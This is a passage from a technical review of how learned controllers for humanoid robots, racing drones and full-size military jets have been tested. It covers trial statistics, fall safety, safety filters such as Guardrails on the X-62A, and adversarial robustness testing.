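Humanoids are harder to keep upright because they balance a high centre of mass over two small feet. Some recent experiments with them include trial counts, so readers can estimate how often the robots fail. *SOLO* (2026), *SSR* (2026), *ParkourFormer* (2026) and *RPL* (2026) describe learned policies for crossing stairs and other obstacles. Two of the papers used the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints.

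| Work | Robot | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SOLO* | Omni | Ten trials on each of seven terrains | 69 of 70 succeeded |
| *SOLO* | Omni | One outdoor route of 1.5 km | Completed without help |
| *SSR* | AgiBot X2 | One outdoor route of 1.3 km | Completed in 40 minutes |
| *ParkourFormer* | Unitree G1 | An outdoor staircase | 19 of 20 succeeded |
| *RPL* | Unitree G1 | A whole obstacle course, there and back | 6 of 10 succeeded |

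The scores differ partly because the SOLO team tested each terrain separately, whereas the RPL team ended a trial at the first misstep anywhere on a course with slopes, stairs and stepping stones. A robot that clears each obstacle 95 per cent of the time clears ten in a row only 60 per cent of the time. Two of the four RPL failures happened on the stepping stones and one on the stairs. The two-kilogram payload, which the robot carried in half of its trials, caused the fourth.

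The SOLO robot succeeded in all ten attempts on six of its terrains. That is good evidence that it can cross them, but it gives only a weak estimate of how often it would fall. A robot that failed one attempt in four would still succeed in all ten attempts about once in every 18 sets of ten. The long outdoor routes add many more steps, but each route was run only once.

### Falling, and why cutting the power can make it worse

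The emergency stop on a factory robot cuts the power, but a walking robot without power falls. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". To stop safely, a balancing robot needs its controller to keep it standing still, so the emergency stop depends on the control policy, which may be the part that has failed. There is no certified method yet for this kind of stop.

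A fall can injure people as well as damage the robot. When an 80-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, it releases about 550 joules, as much as a 5.6-kilogram weight falling ten metres. Limp joints make the impact worse. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 to fall, and setting the joint torque to zero produced the highest accelerations and joint forces.

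An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore needs a backup controller that can bring it to a stable posture. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to recognise the states from which a given backup controller can reliably reach such a posture. These states resemble the recoverable states in a Simplex design, but their boundary is learned from data instead of proved.

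*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice between stopping upright and falling under control. During a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stay upright can be worse than letting it fall. The learned stop policy brought a simulated G1 to a stable stand from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states. It failed from the remaining states, about 6,500, so the robot also needs a controlled way to fall.

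People protect their heads when they fall, and may injure an arm doing so. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a robot has no soft tissue to absorb the impact and does not heal, so a broken knee or wrist can put it out of service. Meng and colleagues therefore trained their robot with a reward that penalizes a blow to the head or hands 2,000 times as heavily as one to the torso or thighs. The trained robot often pulls in its legs to lower its pelvis, braces with its elbows and turns its hands away from the ground.

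Meng and colleagues report that, in more than 5,000 simulated falls, their falling policy cut peak contact force by 68.3 per cent compared with a walking policy that kept trying to walk until impact. The simulated reduction was 59 per cent compared with damping mode, a simpler alternative in which the joints resist movement without holding a posture.

On a real G1, the team measured impulse, which is force multiplied by time. Peak impulse was 367.1 newton-seconds in damping mode and 286.1 with the falling policy, a reduction of 22.1 per cent. The reduction in simulation was 18 per cent, measured over a shorter interval. The hardware test therefore supports the simulated impulse result, but it did not check the larger claim about contact force.

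A falling policy also has to take over at the right moment. Meng and colleagues trained a small network to detect falls that the robot could no longer prevent, on average 0.41 seconds before impact. It misclassified 0.06 per cent of stable states as falls. At 50 checks a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors were evenly spread, but they probably are not, because the test data came from runs that the researchers had disturbed on purpose. The real robot had no false alarms in a set of controlled pushes, but the rate over hours of ordinary walking is unknown.

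The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although Meng and colleagues say that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. Its reward also has no term for people nearby, so a robot that throws out an arm to protect its camera could hit someone.

Recovery after a fall has improved quickly. *ReLoco* (2026) used one policy for walking, running and getting up on Tiangong 3.0, another humanoid. In 47 attempts to make the robot fall, it stayed up five times. In 34, it fell with the policy still running and got up unaided every time. In the other eight, the robot's hardware protection shut it down immediately. If a user had to help the robot after each shutdown, its rate of unaided recovery would be 34 out of 42, or 81 per cent.

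Standing up is also a weak test of recovery, because the robot may fall again. *UniReLo* (2026) counts a recovery only if the robot gets up, continues walking as commanded and avoids a second fall. When the researchers removed the part of training that adapted recovery to the terrain, a G1 could reach its normal height but with its feet too badly placed to continue walking.

### Racing drones against people

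Drone races test learned controllers on real hardware against skilled opponents, although those opponents are trying to win, not to make the drone crash. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced their system, Swift, against three human champions on a course of seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. A pilot of equal skill would win at least 15 about one time in five, so the score alone is modest evidence that Swift was better. Swift also set the fastest race time, by half a second.

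Eight of Swift's ten losses were due to crashes, four into the opponent and four into a gate. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew for the best expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Human pilots could also continue after a crash if the drone still flew, but Swift was not trained to do this.

Part of Swift's success came from correcting the simulator it trained in. The team flew the real drone around the track while a motion capture system recorded its true position. They measured how far off the onboard position estimate was and how the real forces differed from the simulated ones. They added models of both errors to the simulator and continued training there. In races, Swift used only its onboard sensors. The corrections applied to one track under one set of conditions, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn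 that the system can fail if the surroundings look different, for example because the lighting has changed.

The organisers of the 2025 race in Abu Dhabi ruled out this method by banning motion capture and precise measurement of the track. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. Swift's network output a total thrust and rotation rates, which an inner loop turned into motor commands, whereas the network in MonoRace controlled the four motors directly, 500 times a second. That network had three layers of 64 neurons and ran on the drone's flight controller. It is smaller than the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues analysed, although a proof of the whole system would also have to cover the camera.

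MonoRace reached 28.23 metres per second, about 102 kilometres an hour. Another team's system, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reached 43.2 kilometres an hour in the main event and still earned podium places. MonoRace then beat three human world champions in a knockout contest. The published results give no finishing times for its three opponents, or for MonoRace in the final, which suggests that crashes decided these heats more than speed did. MonoRace's best two-lap time was 16.56 seconds, and the fastest human time in the results was 19.14 seconds.

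The fastest networks were less reliable than the slower ones. The most reliable network, which took about 23 seconds, completed 38 of 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to development or hardware problems. The network that won the time trial completed five of seven. Both of its crashes happened when vibration and hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which corrupted the drone's estimate of its own motion. The team changed the software to use a model of the drone's motion whenever the accelerometer passed that limit, and the next three flights succeeded. Those three flights are weak evidence that the change worked, because a drone that crashed half the time would still complete three in a row one time in eight. The main evidence comes from replays of the failed flights, in which the corrected software tracked the drone accurately.

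The camera's cable also bent under acceleration and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images across ten flights. The drone completed the track with half its images corrupted. Two flights ended in crashes. In one of them, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through one gate before it crashed.

MonoRace's software compared camera images with a stored map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that it had no preloaded map. The map gave the drone a large advantage over one that has to find its way through an unfamiliar building. In Anduril's 2026 AI Grand Prix, teams did not know the gate positions beforehand, according to Brejlová in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. They flew identical drones with one camera and no GPS, and some crashed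 in the semi-final.

A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next Abu Dhabi contest in January 2026. He beat a drone from TII Racing by five heats to four after the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) quotes a researcher on the losing team, who said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and that a nearby drone could disturb the sensors enough to cause a loss of control. The same team had set the fastest lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, on a clear track (*A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, Business Wire, 2026).

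Racing drones still have serious difficulty flying near other aircraft. In 2025, MonoRace could not detect other drones and flew into one during a race between four AI systems. In a four-drone race at the 2026 event, two drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spun off course and only one finished. *On Your Own* (2025) lists multi-vehicle racing and state estimation at extreme speeds among the field's open problems. An adversary could easily disrupt a drone that loses control in another drone's wake.

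### Safety filters on real hardware

For the Air Force Research Laboratory, Dunlap and colleagues ran the spacecraft-inspection experiment described earlier with small quadrotors in a cage, where about 1.5 centimetres usually represented one metre in space. A barrier filter had to keep the inspector at least 10 metres from its target and slow it as it approached, with a speed limit of about 0.3 metres per second at 50 metres, for example.

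The team made nine runs. In six of them, the network and filter used simulated positions, and the quadrotor followed the resulting path. One of these six runs used a conventional controller that steered straight towards a collision. The filter kept the simulated spacecraft outside the 10-metre limit, but the quadrotor went inside it because the filter did not receive the quadrotor's actual position.

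In the other three runs, motion capture fed the quadrotor's measured position back to the controller or the filter. In the collision test, even the simulated spacecraft then came closer than the limit allowed. It stayed near the boundary because a barrier filter steers the machine back when it has left the safe set. The filter prevented a collision, but its guarantee that the spacecraft would stay in the safe set did not hold. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a filter that allows for disturbances.

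In the two runs with a network in control, noisy measurements made its thrust commands fluctuate rapidly, and the quadrotor drifted towards the laboratory wall. A separate filter, designed around the quadrotor's dynamics, kept it from hitting the wall. The spacecraft filter did not protect against this collision because it had no limit for the wall.

Filters for legged robots have to deal with contact, and avoiding danger is sometimes not enough. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) put a filter between a walking policy and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, a filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot cross. One that aimed for the far side often got it there, but the robot could then fall on landing. The paper's filter also required the robot to stay safe after landing, and it succeeded significantly more often over 1,000 simulated episodes per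 filter. Those episodes included pushes of up to 30 newtons from a learned opponent. With this filter, the real Go2 also jumped the gap and landed successfully, but the opponent's pushes were used only in simulation.

*CBF-RL* (2025) applies the filter during training, along with rewards for safe behaviour, and removes it afterwards. A humanoid trained this way climbed real stairs without a filter. The method is meant to avoid the dependence on a filter that Hamilton and colleagues found in some simulated agents. However, without the filter, the limits are only soft constraints.

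Keeping both the safety rewards and the filter may work better. In simulations of Digit, another humanoid, *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) scored violations on a scale where an ordinary policy got 1.0. Safety rewards alone lowered the score to 0.13, a filter alone to 0.23, and the two together to zero. The filter alone still allowed violations, which is a reason not to treat any filter as a hard guarantee on a machine as complicated as a humanoid.

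### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models have mostly controlled robot arms, which can usually stop without falling over. Google DeepMind tested an early one, RT-2, in about 6,000 trials on real robots in 2023. It succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training, but 62 per cent of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms. Its predecessor, RT-1, succeeded 32 per cent of the time in those unfamiliar conditions. Training on web images and text helped RT-2 to recognise new objects, but did not teach it new movements. Its largest version made only one to three decisions a second, far too few to balance a robot.

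Later models work better in unfamiliar places. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots running its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data, although the robots still made mistakes in planning and movement.

LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 simulation study, changed the lighting, camera position, objects and wording of instructions one at a time. Modest changes to the camera position or the robot's starting pose cut success from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent. Changing the instruction often had little effect, because the models tended to ignore it and repeat the movement that matched the scene. Such a robot might also ignore an instruction to leave something alone, even though its steady scores would look like robustness. Real arms may behave differently, so this needs checking on hardware before anyone relies on spoken or written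 commands for safety.

### Operators, chosen terrain and missing failures

The walking robots did not choose their own routes in these experiments. A person steered the SOLO robot with a joystick and could guide it around a hole that the policy might not have handled. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and its humanoid had to stop and stand still before switching between them, which would make it an easy target in combat. A robot also slipped on the edge of a stair and fell during that paper's experiments.

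Most results also come from very few machines. All the SOLO hardware trials used the same robot, so they don't show how much the policy's performance varies between robots of the same model, or after a year of wear. The SSR team also reported high success rates when it repeated its tests on a second type of humanoid, which is better evidence that the training method transfers to other robots.

Outdoor demonstrations need particularly careful interpretation because researchers choose which runs to show. *Booster Lab* (2026) includes snapshots of a humanoid running over gravel and a speed bump, which show that the robot did this at least once. ParkourFormer already claims stable walking on unseen terrain, but states that success rates for four outdoor terrains will stay blank until the team has recorded the trials. Bahnam and colleagues were unusually open, publishing crash counts and explaining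 the faults behind them.

Laboratories also rarely test a robot against someone trying to make it fall. Meng and colleagues came close when they used a rope to trip a G1 running at 3 metres per second, but they intended it to fall and studied only how it landed.

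## Flight tests on full-size aircraft

Neural networks helped to control a full-size fighter more than twenty years before the X-62A's dogfights. In *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) trace the work to a NASA and Boeing programme that used a modified F-15B and ran from 1999 to 2009. Williams writes in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team wanted a controller that would improve normal flying and stabilise the aircraft after a control surface jammed or broke.

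Engineers trained the first networks on the ground, using data on the F-15's aerodynamics. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights in four weeks, at speeds up to Mach 1.2. NASA said the system worked extremely well but overshot a little in pitch, and some pilots called it "a bit sloppy".

### NASA's learning F-15

Unlike most learned controllers, the second F-15 system, which first flew in 2006, kept learning in the air. A conventional controller still did most of the work. It compared the pilot's stick movements with a model of how a well-behaved aircraft should respond, and calculated the control surface positions that would produce that response. Three small networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, then added corrections. Each correction was a weighted sum of inputs such as sensor readings and pilot commands:

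correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

Every 0.0125 seconds, the system adjusted each weight in proportion to its input and to the difference between the desired and actual response. A damping term kept the weights from growing without limit. The networks also had dead zones, thresholds below which they ignored errors. The engineers set these at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when flying a healthy aircraft in the simulator.

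In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe how two test pilots flew the aircraft with simulated damage. One kind of damage changed how the canards, the small wings ahead of the main wing, moved and made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The other froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control pitch and much of the roll. A pitch command then produced half the intended pitching force and an unwanted roll.

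The pilots flew in formation with an F-18 and then tracked it through a 3 g turn with a gun sight. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), first without the networks and then with them. The networks mostly helped with the altered canards. With the networks on, one pilot found that the damaged aircraft handled as well in formation as the healthy one. The other found that pitch control improved in the tracking turn but roll control got worse.

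### How adaptation made the handling worse

The frozen stabilator gave worse results. At two of the three positions where the engineers froze it, the second pilot rated fine roll control in formation at 7 with the networks on, compared with overall ratings of 4 and 3 for the same task without them. He had run into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and make them worse. The first pilot flew the same task without any such roll oscillation.

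Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced the oscillation during formation flying by putting the network weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft. One weight in the pitch network, which fed roll commands into pitch control, had grown large enough to distort the roll response and contribute to the oscillation. A larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the effect, but that weight barely changed during the task. Formation flying mostly needs pitch corrections, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, where the weights do not adapt, even while the aircraft was oscillating.

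At the third stabilator position, the pitch weight also grew, but the roll weight was large enough to offset it and the oscillation did not appear. The same aircraft with much the same damage could therefore handle differently from one flight to the next, depending on how the pilot had moved the stick. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the system's behaviour "was not always consistent". This is a serious problem for certification, because a test of a learning controller covers only the weights it had during that test.

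The pilots were also learning. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position and no network running, the first pilot rated the two parts of the task 6 and 5 on his first attempt, then rated both 3 on a later flight. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not practised on milder failures. They also reported that the system had needed a great deal of tuning in the simulator, which they said contradicted the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures.

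### A limiter for a runaway network

The learning software ran on a single computer with no backup. Its designers worried most about a hardover, a sudden and sustained command that drives a control surface towards its limit. Their first safeguard automatically returned the aircraft to conventional control when a measurement such as g-force or roll rate passed a set value.

Larson, Burken and colleagues show in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* why the trip was inadequate. In a simulated nose-up hardover, the trip disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching so fast that the load still rose to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the trip value, so the network stayed connected.

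The engineers therefore added a second safeguard, a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands without waiting for the aircraft to respond. It placed a moving window around the current command. The command could change at any rate inside the window, but the window moved slowly. A steady correction for damage could build up over time, but a sudden large command hit the edge of the window. The limiter then limited the command, stopped the network's learning and, if the command stayed at the edge for a fraction of a second, disconnected the network. In the simulated nose-up hardover, this kept the peak load to about 2.3 g.

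The limiter caused no false alarms during normal flying, but it disconnected the system a few times when pilots flew aggressively. This would be a bigger problem in combat, where a pilot with a damaged aircraft might have to fly aggressively to survive.

### The redesign, and what followed

NASA then redesigned the networks. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that one of the original inputs had closely followed the error signal, which pushed its weight in one direction and made the controller overreact. The engineers removed that input, gave each network a single dead zone, slowed learning during abrupt manoeuvres and let unneeded weights shrink.

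With the stabilator frozen and no network, the aircraft's roll rate differed from the desired value by up to 14 degrees per second. The first network did no better, but the redesigned one halved the error to 7 degrees per second. Average pilot ratings for fine tracking in formation, where lower is better, were 4 without a network, 5 with the first design and 3 with the second. Burken and colleagues warned that a firm conclusion would need more ratings. Still, the redesign is good evidence that engineers can use flight tests to find a fault in a learning controller and then correct it.

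The F-15B retired in January 2009. According to Emami and colleagues, the goal of NASA's next project was adaptive controllers that were simpler and easier to verify. Bosworth, the F-15 project's chief engineer, planned to run such controllers on an F/A-18 with several redundant processors, so they would no longer rely on one computer.

### The X-62A and its protections

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. It has flown since the 1990s as a trainer and research aircraft for test pilots. The Air Force later added a system that lets experimental software send it flight commands, so engineers can try a learned agent without rebuilding the jet.

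Each safety pilot on board can disconnect the agent. The test team restricts the conditions in which it may fly, and automatic trips disconnect it if the aircraft leaves those conditions. The conventional flight control system stabilises the jet throughout. These protections make it reasonable to fly software that nobody can certify, but they also mean that a safe flight is evidence about the agent, the pilots and the trips together, rather than the agent alone.

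The simulated F-15 hardover also shows that a trip needs a margin. The trip value must be low enough that the aircraft can still recover from the motion it has when the trip occurs, but a lower value interrupts more flights. A safety pilot faces the same problem and takes longer to react.

### From simulator to dogfight

Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew its own software in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and the test team varied the starting conditions. In the same series of tests, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) programme flew agents against simulated opponents at longer range.

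DARPA's programme manager said that the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations. The flights showed that the agents could control a real jet, but DARPA gave no figures for these differences, so it is unclear how well simulation had predicted the agents' behaviour. The programme had also saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft. This was reasonable given the X-62A's protections, but a project without such an aircraft could not safely skip that stage.

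The ACE team began testing against real opponents in 2023. Kohler reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and later attacked nose to nose. The safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights.

Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team sometimes changed the flight control software within a day. According to a DARPA video it cites, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials refused to say how often the agent won, citing national security. Without that figure, nobody outside the programme can judge whether the agent fought well while flying safely or was safe because it was cautious.

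The flights are evidence that a skilled test team with a specially equipped aircraft can try AI agents of this kind without an accident. They are weaker evidence that such AI can be used safely in aerospace, though Kohler's release describes them as proof of this. The commandant of the Test Pilot School, Colonel James Valpiani, told reporters that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. DARPA reports that the combat flights continued in 2024.

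### Missiles, infrared sensors and the Gripen E

Later X-62A projects tested other parts of air combat. Have Remy, announced in February 2026, covered missile evasion and included more than 100 test points, each a planned manoeuvre or condition with a stated criterion for success. Testers do not fire live missiles at crewed aircraft, so such results depend on a model of the missile. An agent could learn to evade the modelled missile by turning at exactly the right moment, but turn too early or too late against a real missile with a different seeker or motor.

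Have Heat followed in April 2026, with 27 intercepts in eight flights using a live infrared sensor. This partly answered Search's objection that the agent in the dogfights received the other aircraft's data directly. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well, but the aircraft has to estimate the distance because the sensor does not measure it directly. The sensor can also lose the target against cloud or warm ground. Twenty-seven intercepts can cover only a few combinations of weather, background and approach angle, and a cooperative target does not try to hide its heat or use decoy flares.

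After the X-62A, another full-size jet, the Gripen E, flew under such an agent. Its Swedish manufacturer, Saab, made three flights in May and June 2025 with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. A safety pilot was on board, and a real Gripen D was the opponent in the third flight. The engagements were beyond visual range, which leaves more time to intervene than at close range. Two aircraft that start 50 miles apart and close at 1,200 miles per hour take two and a half minutes to meet, while the jets in the closest X-62A passes were about a second apart.

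The Gripen flights are useful evidence because they involved a different airframe and a different developer. But the public account comes from the companies that sell the aircraft and the agent, and three flights are too few to establish a failure rate.

### Guardrails and a pilot told to break the limits

The best-documented safety tests on the X-62A were five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues used them to test Guardrails, the filter that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. The test team told a human pilot to try to break the limits. The flights included 14 test points, and the table describes the results that the team published in detail.

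| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The filter's command stayed within the limits, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g |
| A floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft | Started just under 21,000 ft, pushed up against the ceiling and then down against the floor | The jet stayed between the two |
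| A virtual boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned to fly alongside the boundary and did not cross it |
| The boundary and a floor | Flew at the boundary with the nose about five degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and stayed above the floor, and the pilot later took over |
| The boundary, a floor and the g limits | Turned towards the boundary twice while descending | The jet crossed neither limit, and the filter capped the commanded pull at 4 g |
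| The same three | Tried repeatedly to break the limits for ten minutes | The jet crossed neither the boundary nor the floor, but the measured load slightly exceeded its limits |

In the altitude test, Singletary and colleagues also wanted to preserve the pilot's comfort and authority, so the filter had to act smoothly, resist only movement towards a limit and always leave the pilot some control. It did all three, although the jet bobbed near the altitude floor. The filter quickly returned control when the pilot turned away from a limit.

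Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. That is fair for the altitude and boundary results, but whether the g results count as a success depends on the criterion. The measured load slightly overshot 4 g because the real controls are more complicated than the filter's model of them. The overshoot did no reported harm, but it would have failed a test that required the measured load never to exceed 4 g. The team suggests either lowering the limit on the command or using a better model of the controls.

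In some tests, the jet also lost speed rapidly, a danger that the filter did not cover. A jet can stay above its floor and inside its boundary but still become so slow that it may be unable to pull the load needed for the next recovery. The team proposes adding limits on pitch angle and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

Some of the conditions were mild. At 250 metres per second, a wings-level jet pulling 4 g loses about 8 metres of height levelling out from a five-degree dive, compared with 278 metres from a 30-degree dive. The floor of 18,700 feet was about 16,000 feet above the airfield, so if the jet had gone below it, the team would have lost a test point but not the aircraft. A first test should be this cautious, but it leaves steep dives close to the ground untested.

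Other conditions came close to what the limits allowed. In the fifth test in the table, the jet banked to about 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes 1/cos 75°, or 3.9 g, so the 4 g limit left almost nothing for climbing. At 76 degrees, a level turn would take more than 4 g, so the jet could have held its height only by breaking the g limit or reducing its bank.

Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of research into products, so he has a commercial interest in the result. The article is more credible because it reports the overshoots, the bobbing and the lost speed, but no independent team has yet published a repeat of the tests.

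### A learned agent and a filter in the same aircraft

The Guardrails flights did not test a learned agent. Singletary and colleagues present the filter as suitable for both human and AI pilots, and in theory it is, because the proof holds for any stream of commands. But an agent may respond to the filter differently from a person. Suppose the filter gives half the control to a backup manoeuvre that commands 1 g. If the agent commands 3 g, the blend is only 2 g. An agent that detects the shortfall can command 5 g, which brings the blend to 3 g. The backup takes over completely near the limit, so this should not make the jet exceed the limit, but it could make the jet reach it faster and oscillate more. An agent that makes 50 decisions a second could also react to every small change in the filter's share of control.

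NASA's F-15 flew with both a learning network and a hard-coded limiter, which sometimes disconnected the system. The limiter restricted sudden commands but did not calculate whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground or a boundary. On a much smaller scale, Dunlap and colleagues flew quadrotors with trained networks whose commands passed through barrier filters.

The 2023 dogfights may come closer to testing a safety filter with a learned agent in control. Breaking Defense reports that the ACE team wrote safety algorithms for its agents, but neither its article nor Kohler's release explains how these worked, how often they intervened or whether they used a proven safe set. A useful public test would repeat the Guardrails programme with an agent in control, and count the filter's interventions and any limits the aircraft broke. It would also include an agent trained to break the limits,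 because a human pilot may miss weaknesses that an optimiser would find.

### What fourteen successes show

If each test point is an independent trial with the same chance p of success, the chance of 14 successes in a row is p¹⁴. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.05 to the power 1/14, or about 0.81. With 95 per cent confidence, therefore, 14 successes rule out only success rates below about 81 per cent, so the filter could still fail almost one time in five.

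The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials. The rows for Have Remy and Have Heat assume that every trial succeeded, because the published counts are not success rates. These rows therefore show the most that could be proved from the counts.

| Successes without a failure | True success rate could be as low as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | Guardrails, counting each flight as one trial |
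| 14 | 81% | Guardrails, counting test points |
| 27 | 89% | Have Heat's intercepts |
| 100 | 97% | Have Remy's test points |
| 299 | 99% | |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | |

The first two rows differ because test points in one flight are not fully independent. They share the weather, the fuel state, the software and often the pilot, so a fault that depends on any of these tends to show up at every test point in the flight or at none. The strength of the Guardrails evidence is somewhere between the two rows.

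Flight-test teams also start with the mildest conditions and work up, as NASA did with its simulated failures, and they stop if something looks wrong. This protects the crew, but the planned test points are not a random sample of the conditions an aircraft would meet in service, so the success rate applies only to those points.

The proof, the simulations and the physics all give reasons to expect Guardrails to fail less often than the one time in five that the low bounds allow. The flights add less to those reasons than a score of 100 per cent suggests. They were most useful for exposing unexpected problems. For example, one flight was enough to show that the measured load could overshoot.

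### Hours without a loss

For accidents, engineers usually count flying hours instead of trials. If aircraft are lost at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of no loss in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance is 5 per cent when λ is about 3/T. If a fleet has flown T hours without a loss, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its loss rate is no higher than 3/T.

To show that the loss rate is at most one aircraft per 100,000 hours, the fleet must fly 300,000 hours without a loss. A single test aircraft flying two hours every day would take about 410 years to do this. If one aircraft were lost, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 hours. Five hundred aircraft flying 300 hours a year each could collect 300,000 hours in two years, but the air force would already have bought them and put them into service.

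The flights of 2022 and 2023 are nowhere near this scale. If the 21 flights that Kohler reports lasted an hour and a half each, they total about 32 hours, which rules out only loss rates higher than about one every ten and a half hours. Nobody believes that the X-62A is that dangerous, because it has safety pilots and conventional flight controls, not because of its record with learned agents. The part of its safety record that is due to those protections would not apply to a future aircraft without them.

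The count is even weaker evidence because the software kept changing. The ACE team was still developing its agents during testing and changed thousands of lines of code between flights, so the flights cannot be pooled as if they had tested one finished product.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Both calculations assume that the future will resemble the tests. The first assumes the same chance of success in every trial, and the second assumes a constant rate of loss. Failures caused by wear, weather and pilot error can roughly satisfy these assumptions, because none of them involves someone studying the aircraft for weaknesses.

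An enemy will try to create the situations in which a controller fails. Suppose a controller fails in one in every 1,000 situations that testers would normally choose. It has a 99 per cent chance of passing all of 14 tests and a 74 per cent chance of passing all of 299. If an enemy learns how to create the dangerous situation, for example by approaching from a particular angle while releasing flares, the controller may fail nearly every time, because the tests measured how common the situation was when nobody was trying to cause it.

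In the Guardrails tests, the pilot could try to break the limits only by moving the stick, and he did so with accurate sensors and an undamaged aircraft. An enemy cannot use the stick, but may be able to mislead the sensors, damage a control surface or force the jet into a position where two limits conflict. Even thousands of successful trials against the pilot would therefore be weak evidence that the limits would hold against an enemy.

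The assumption of a constant loss rate is just as doubtful. An enemy learns from each engagement, so losses may be rare at first and rise sharply once it finds a weakness. Aircraft that carry the same network share its weaknesses, so a tactic that works against one may work against the whole fleet in the same week. Three hundred thousand hours of peacetime flying would not reveal this risk. Retraining the network to remove the weakness would produce a new controller with no flying hours.

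## Deliberate attacks on learned controllers

An opponent can make a machine move wrongly in three ways. The opponent can change the physical situation, for example by shoving a robot or flying in a way that was absent from the policy's training. It can cause false sensor readings, so that the policy responds appropriately to a situation that does not exist. Or it can compromise the software, either on the finished machine or while engineers are training the policy. Researchers have demonstrated sensor and software attacks on real robots, but they have tested most physical attacks by learned opponents only in simulation.

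### A learned attacker against a walking robot

In the most thorough experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich (*Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, 2024) trained a second policy only to make a legged robot fail. This attacker lost a point for every time step the robot stayed up, and earned smaller rewards when the body tilted or shook or a joint exceeded its torque limit. At first its attacks flipped between opposite extremes, which real disturbances seldom do. The researchers then penalised large weights in the attacker's network. This capped the network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how sharply the output can change with the input, and made the attacks change smoothly.

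Their first target was a simple policy without cameras, which walked a simulated ANYmal over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The attacker could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. For comparison, the team ran four standard push tests within the same limit:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
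- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned attacker made it fall every time. The standard tests show that random pushes rarely topple the robot, but they don't show how it responds to the worst sequence of pushes, which almost never occurs by chance.

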